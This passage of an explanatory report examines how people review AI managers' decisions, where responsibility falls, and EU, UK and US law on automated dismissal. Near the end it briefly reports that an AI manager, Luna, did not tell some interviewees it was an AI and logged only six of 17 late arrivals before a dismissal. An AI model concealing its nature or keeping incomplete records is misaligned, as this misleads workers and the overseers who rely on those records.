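The label did matter to managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those surveyed. Calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool reduced their error detection by about 16%, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which cites the version of the paper published in July 2026. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label has an effect only where people already take the idea of an AI employee seriously.

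Some accounts make the finding sound broader than it is. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (BCG, 2026) and *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) both report that managers caught 18% fewer errors, but neither mentions that the effect appeared only in firms with AI agents on their organization charts. In the March draft of the paper, the 16% is the fall in F1, a score that reflects false alarms as well as missed errors.

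The managers who reviewed less carefully were also 44% more likely to ask for a second review. This was partly sensible, because the experiment paid managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they had caught most. In the comparison group, 98% of managers asked when it was free and 45% when it could cost them money.

A second reviewer helps only if the two don't rely on each other. If there are ten errors, one person who catches 40% of them leaves six. Two people who each independently catch 34% leave between four and five. But if each leaves the hard work to the other and catches only 15%, about seven remain, which is worse than having one reviewer.

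The label also changed whom managers held responsible. They assigned themselves nine percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents and assigned the AI eight points more. One manager, whose firm has an agent called Kevin, told the researchers that when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

One reason for caution about these results is the small sample. If the 23% share also held among the people who finished the experiment, the group that showed the effect had about 190 managers, or some 60 for each label. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The manager had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and it is reasonable to check a new tool more closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not review his work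 less carefully. Firms that put agents on their charts may also differ from other firms, although Wiles and colleagues found that industry, company size and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern.

ALEX-3 was also a subordinate that drafted documents. No experiment has tested how people review the decisions of an AI that outranks some of their colleagues. Reviewers might defer to it more, or watch it more closely because people's jobs are at stake.

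Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for its mistakes. Matthew Kropp, another of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that some person has to be responsible, because software can't be. In Huang and colleagues' model, this would give the owner more reason to check, since she would have more to lose from an error. But making someone responsible for 200 decisions a week would be unfair, and probably ineffective, if she didn't have the time to read them or the power to change them.

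### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies still make flawed systems seem acceptable, so governments adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected, and vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Appeals are a weak remedy because they come after the harm. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes him warning against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote.

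His argument also applies to employers, including those that must offer human review by law. Suppose a chain's human managers get eight of every 200 decisions wrong. The chain is considering an AI manager that would get ten wrong, but it expects a reviewer to catch nine of those, so the AI looks like a large improvement. If the reviewer catches only four, six errors remain, which is still better than before. If she catches only one, nine remain. The chain has then made its decisions worse by relying on a safeguard it never tested, and it can blame the reviewer for the errors.

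One reply to Green is that people sometimes do catch a machine's mistakes. He himself cites Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screening reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. They knew the details of each report, so they could judge a case without relying on the algorithm's score. A store manager who knows why Dana was late is in a similar position, but a head-office reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is not.

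Catching four errors in ten is still better than catching none once a firm has decided to use the system, but Green is mainly concerned with the decision to adopt it. He would require government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and then submit the case for public review. Public review could also create false confidence if the public approved a flawed system, so the evidence is the most valuable part of the proposal.

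An employer could collect such evidence fairly cheaply. Wiles and colleagues planted errors in documents to measure how well managers reviewed them. A firm could do the same with its AI manager's decisions, as long as it removed the planted errors before they affected anyone. If a reviewer caught 20 out of 50 errors, her true rate would probably be between about 26% and 54%. In the example above, she must catch more than 20% for the AI manager to be an improvement, so this estimate would be precise enough for the firm to decide.

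### Letting workers help design the system

Companies can consult workers about the software that will manage them. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an OECD laboratory experiment on this at three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, which represents a firm's employees, then discussed how the system should operate.

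They agreed on a design that they thought would keep the firm's productivity gains and make the jobs better. This suggests that harsh settings aren't always necessary for efficiency. A firm may choose them simply because it didn't consult the people who would have noticed the problem.

Consulting workers can also prevent errors that a reviewer would otherwise have to catch one at a time. Suppose four of the AI manager's ten weekly mistakes are warnings to people whose bus was late. If Dana and her colleagues point this out, and the shop tells the agent to check the bus company's records first, it could avoid all four mistakes. The reviewer needs 13 hours to catch that many.

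The experiment is encouraging but small. Participants judged that the design would preserve productivity, which is weaker evidence than a year-long factory trial, and Milanez calls for research with more people, industries and countries. German works councils also have legal rights over technology that monitors staff, so managers there have good reason to take workers' objections seriously. Without a union or works council, Dana's employer could ask for her opinion and then ignore it. Even a sincere consultation can go out of date, because an AI manager that writes its own rules may adopt a new one the following week.

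## Who is legally answerable for an AI manager's decisions?

Andon Labs employed the worker who lost a job at the San Francisco gift shop, so any legal claim would have been against Andon Labs, not Luna. The same would be true in almost every legal system, because an AI agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it. But a worker who knows whom to sue still needs to know whether the dismissal was lawful and how to find out the reason for it. The rules on both points differ widely between countries, and several of these rules changed in 2026.

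### Can anyone fairly be blamed?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody may be to blame when a machine that learns does harm. We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, and its operator can learn this from the manual. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, neither can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

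The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes accidents in which the blame fell on the nearest person, who had little control over what happened. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had suddenly handed control to pilots who rarely flew by hand, and much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes. A store manager who has to approve 200 of an AI manager's decisions a week is in a similar position.

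Lawyers can reply to Matthias that the employer is always answerable. Human employees are unpredictable too, and the law has long made employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The employer chose to have the work done this way and profits from it. A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected what it understood to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

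Holding the employer liable works well for compensation but not for everything else. Some laws require proof that an employer meant to discriminate, which is hard to apply when a language model chose whom to dismiss. The employer's liability gives Dana someone to hold responsible, which closes the gap Matthias described, but the company can still discipline the store manager who clicked "approve". That manager could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

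Some people have proposed making the AI itself answerable. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage they caused. Companies are already legal persons although they have no minds, and an AI with its own insured fund could pay victims without anyone having to work out which human was at fault. But Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability.

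If an AI agent could be a legal person, a chain could make it the legal employer of its staff, give it £10,000 and let it go bankrupt after the first successful claim. For employment, I find no good answer to that objection in the case for personhood. Compulsory insurance would provide the same fund for paying claims while keeping the chain liable. In 2024, Utah's legislature barred public bodies in the state from recognising AI as a legal person.

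### An automated dismissal in the EU

Suppose Dana's shop is in an EU country and its AI manager dismisses her by email after her third late arrival in a month. Nobody at the company has read the email. Most EU countries require a valid reason for dismissing an employee, so she may have a claim under ordinary employment law regardless of how the decision was made. EU law also has rules about the software.

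The most important rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Dana's employer would struggle to use any of them. Human managers routinely dismiss people without automation, so it is hardly necessary, and regulators are reluctant to accept an employee's consent because employees can't easily refuse.

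The employer's best defence is to claim that a human was involved. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this defence in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that a specialised team of staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions and Ola to explain how it used scores such as a driver's estimated probability of fraud. Both companies had argued that the information was a trade secret, but the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold all of it. Uber was slow to comply, and a Dutch court later ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

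In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice weakened another argument an employer might make, that the AI only made a recommendation. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, it ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant credit. If courts apply this to employment, an AI manager's recommendation could fall under Article 22 whenever the person signing it off nearly always agrees. The legal test would then depend on who really controlled the decision, which would bring the law closer to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority.

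Regulators can also enforce Article 22, but slowly. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine was the second-largest ever under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed the fine, which it called disproportionate, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. CNIL's and Uber's statements may both be true, because the fine covers events between 2018 and 2022 and Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful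 automated decision-making*.

The case began with a complaint that 171 French drivers made in 2020. They waited six years for a decision, which is still not final, and none of the fine goes to them. To get compensation under the GDPR, each driver would have to bring a separate claim and prove a loss.

### Which EU duties apply now

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive is much more specific. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a platform. The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or substantially changing them.

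The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee their automated systems the training and authority to override those systems. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. These rules are meant to address the "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for the failures of automated systems they have little control over.

None of this would help Dana, who works in a shop, because the directive covers only people who work through digital platforms, about 43 million in the EU (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). If she delivered the shop's goods through an app instead, her protection would depend on her country, because a directive requires governments to pass national laws. The deadline for these laws was 2 December 2026, and only four of the 27 member states met it (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four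 EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

Simet and Bacciarelli named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia among the four countries that had adopted laws by 1 December. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which is tagged alongside those three in a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not published a draft.

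In the other 23 countries, a courier generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A worker who loses out because the government was late may be able to claim damages from the state. The European Commission can also take late governments to court. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a €34 million fine that Germany received in 2025 for its delay over a whistle-blower directive.

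The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers shops. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate performance, or allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision.

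*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months. The EU did not shorten the list of duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) sides with those who think the Act demands too much, and argues that the reform only gave the EU more time. Workers have a different reason to be disappointed, because they must wait longer for rights that Parliament approved in 2024.

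| EU rule | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act ban on most emotion recognition at work | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act duty to disclose that someone is dealing with an AI | In force since August 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws in only four countries by the deadline |
| AI Act duties for high-risk employment systems | From 2 December 2027 |

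Some of the people Luna interviewed learned that it was an AI only because they asked. Under the EU's disclosure rule, the developer of an agent like Luna must now design it to tell people that it is an AI, unless that would already be obvious.

### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, allows an employer to let software make significant decisions alone. The employer must tell the worker about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if she asks. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

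In an EU country, Dana's employer would usually need a person to consider the dismissal before sending it. In Britain, the AI manager can send it first, and a person has to review it only if Dana objects. She would be without wages during the review, and people who expect to lose or don't know their rights won't ask for one.

British employment law partly makes up for this. An employer must have a fair reason for a dismissal and follow a reasonable procedure, which normally means investigating, holding a meeting and allowing an appeal. A dismissal email from an AI agent, with no meeting, would probably fail that test. But most employees can claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a period that falls to six months on 1 January 2027. If Dana had worked in the shop for a year, she could have a strong claim over an email sent in January 2027 but none over one sent the month before.

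### The same dismissal in the United States

In almost every American state, an employer can dismiss someone for being late, or for no reason at all. The main exceptions are reasons the law forbids, such as race, sex, age or disability. An American lawyer would therefore first ask whether Dana's dismissal was discriminatory.

An AI manager could discriminate without anyone intending it to. Suppose a chain of shops has a lateness rule that leads its AI manager to keep 95% of white workers but 75% of Black workers, because more of the Black workers depend on unreliable buses. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. Here the Black workers' rate is 79% of the white workers' (75 ÷ 95), just below the threshold. The chain would then have to show that the rule was necessary for the business. Even if it could, workers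 might win by proving that a less harmful rule, such as a 9:15 start, would have worked just as well.

This kind of claim, called disparate impact, works well for challenging an AI manager's decisions because it doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which leaves most enforcement to private lawsuits.

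The leading lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells the software, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WFTV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday, though not the employer, could be liable as the employers' "agent", which in law means someone who acts on another's behalf. Under that theory, a vendor that employers use to help reject applicants may also be liable for discrimination.

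In May 2025, Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, she again refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that when Workday argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply, she called the argument "odd" and said it could expose the company to the laws of all 50 states.

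On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and to refuse the applicants permission to sue as a class, which could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It points out that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also argues that no evidence shows its AI scored the people who joined the collective.

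The point about configuration is serious, because a feature that an employer never switched on can't have harmed its applicants. The argument about missing evidence is less appealing, because a rejected applicant can't see whether software scored her. If Workday wins, the 15,000 would have to sue separately, and few could afford to. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

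### What the states have added

Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut statute has barred employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. The statute adopts the lawyers' reply to Matthias.

HB 3773, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. It bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. Employers must tell workers that they use AI for these purposes, and may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The postcode rule could apply to an AI manager that learned to give fewer shifts to people from distant neighbourhoods. However, the law gives Dana no right to an explanation or a human review.

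California has gone furthest. Since October 2025, its Civil Rights Council's regulations have applied the state's discrimination law to automated decisions and required employers to keep the related records for four years. Under separate privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 larger businesses will have to tell workers before using an automated system for significant decisions, explain the result to anyone who asks and, in most cases, offer a way to opt out or appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many systems fall outside the privacy regulations because the underlying law covers only certain businesses. A single gift shop would probably be too small to be covered.

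The state's "No Robo Bosses" bills are aimed directly at AI managers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025, complaining that it would impose notices on businesses that used even harmless tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a revised version, SB 947. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays reports by CNBC and the Guardian, describes how it works:

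1. An employer may not rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone.
2. If it relies "primarily" on AI, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, peer reviews or the personnel file.
3. The worker must get a written notice that AI was primarily used, a description of the data about her that it used, and the name of a person who can explain more.

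California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so Luna's former colleague could not have relied on SB 947 in July. The bill might not have changed the outcome, because people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and knew about earlier conversations with the employee. The notice would have been more useful, because it would have shown the employee what Luna had recorded, including that Luna had logged only six of 17 late arrivals.

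Other laws in the same package ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and the use of AI to monitor or predict workers' emotional states, according to *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026).

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. On 14 May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions. Its draft rules include meaningful human review.

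Colorado may not enforce it from that date. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law. But in late November, Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the deadline for businesses to comply, and the attorney general's draft rules kept that date.

Congress could override some of these laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would block certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The freeze would apply to state laws on AI development, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), so a law about how employers use AI might survive it. In September, Stan's *Senate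 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Neither draft had passed by the end of that month, when Congress seemed unlikely to act before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't repeal a state law by itself.

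### What a worker gets under each law

The table compares the rights of a worker whom an AI manager has dismissed. Some of these rights have not started yet.

| Law | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | That solely automated decisions are used | Meaningful information about the logic | Usually needed before the decision | No general right |
| Platform Work Directive | How systems monitor and decide | Written reasons | A human must decide, and review it on request | Yes, through representatives |
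| AI Act, from December 2027 | Before use, and when it affects her | AI's role and main reasons | Competent people must oversee the system | Information only |
| United Kingdom | After the decision | Information about the decision | Only if she asks | No general right |
| California's SB 947 | That AI was primarily used | Data used, and a person to ask | Before the decision, with other evidence | No |
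| Illinois's HB 3773 | That the employer uses AI | No | No | No |

The Platform Work Directive gives workers the most rights on paper, but it covers the fewest employers, and most countries have not implemented it. The right to be consulted is the rarest, though some workers have it under other laws, such as those that give German works councils a say.

A remedy can matter more to a dismissed worker than any of these rights. If the reviewer just repeats the AI's reasons, Dana needs a court or tribunal that can order compensation or give her the job back. European and British employment law offers that to workers who have been employed long enough. In Illinois, she could win only by showing discrimination. If she was late only because her bus was unreliable, and the rule affected all groups equally, she would have received notice but nothing else. SB 947 would at least require a person to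 look for other evidence, but it wouldn't give Californians general protection from dismissal without a good reason.

### What employers and unions want

American employers mostly object to how much these laws cover and how soon they take effect. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, raised both objections to Colorado's draft rules. The attorney general had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the Chamber that this promise wasn't binding and that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the deadline. He asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. He also asked for a narrower presumption about when a system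 has materially influenced a decision.

The complaint about timing is reasonable, since a firm can't train reviewers on rules that don't yet exist. The second request would harm workers more. A narrower presumption would leave Dana to prove how much weight her employer gave the AI's output, which only the employer knows. The privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer groups asked Colorado for stronger rules instead.

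Unions want a human to make decisions about discipline and dismissal, and they want limits on surveillance. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored several of the bills that Newsom signed, declared victory. Johnson (2026) took a similar view in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Annette Bernhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, told Merchant that it was a "breakthrough moment" but that there was "much more to be done". In Europe, Stawiska reports, unions mainly fear that governments will use the new directive as an opportunity to weaken existing labour laws.

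Unions and employers can both accept human review because it lets unions say that a person is in charge and lets employers keep the software. That is perhaps a reason for suspicion, since review can satisfy both sides without catching bad decisions. None of these laws requires employers to measure how well reviewers catch bad decisions, as a test with planted errors would.

### Where the rules fit conversational agents badly

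Most of these rules assume that software produces a score and a person then acts on it. An AI manager that talks to people and writes its own instructions differs from this in several ways.

The laws require a human to review a recommendation after the AI makes it, but at Andon Market a human also prompted the recommendation beforehand. An employer that did this could record the human's review as a second, independent judgement. SB 947 requires a description of only the worker's data, which might not reveal the prompting. A requirement to disclose the whole exchange, including what people typed, would reveal it.

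SB 947's requirement for other evidence has a similar weakness. A manager's evaluation can corroborate a score if a person wrote the evaluation. But where the AI manager also writes the evaluations and keeps the personnel file, the reviewer would be checking the AI's score against records produced by the same AI.

A language model's decisions are also harder to explain. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people must be able to understand the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company with a scoring formula can say that a different income would have changed the result, but a language model's stated reason for dismissing Dana may not be the real one. An employer could get closer to the real reason by saving all of the model's input, then running the case again with one fact changed,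 such as the number of late arrivals or the tone of Dana's last message. No law in the table clearly requires employers to do this.

Many laws also apply only to a single important decision, such as a dismissal, but an AI manager makes dozens of small ones. If it gradually cuts Dana's shifts until she resigns, no single rota looks significant enough to trigger Article 22, and SB 947 covers discipline and termination rather than ordinary scheduling. She would have to persuade a court to treat the series of cuts as one decision.

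Workers also reveal things in conversation that a clock-in record doesn't contain. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't cover an agent that concludes from Dana's typed messages that she is depressed. The Platform Work Directive is stricter. It forbids platforms to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or about their private conversations, but it is unclear whether a chat with the AI manager counts as private. In Britain, a permitted automated decision could become a restricted one if the agent took into account one remark by Dana about her migraines, and the employer might never know whether it had.

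Finally, an agent can change faster than a platform can consult workers about it. Platforms must consult workers' representatives about substantial changes to their systems, a rule that suits changes like a new pay formula. The directive doesn't specify whether replacing the language model counts as a substantial change, though Andon Labs' tests suggested that different models can treat staff very differently. If a shop owner uses a general-purpose assistant to manage staff, the AI Act may also treat her as the system's provider from December 2027, because she gave it a purpose that its developer had not intended. She would then have the much heavier duties of a company that builds high-risk AI.
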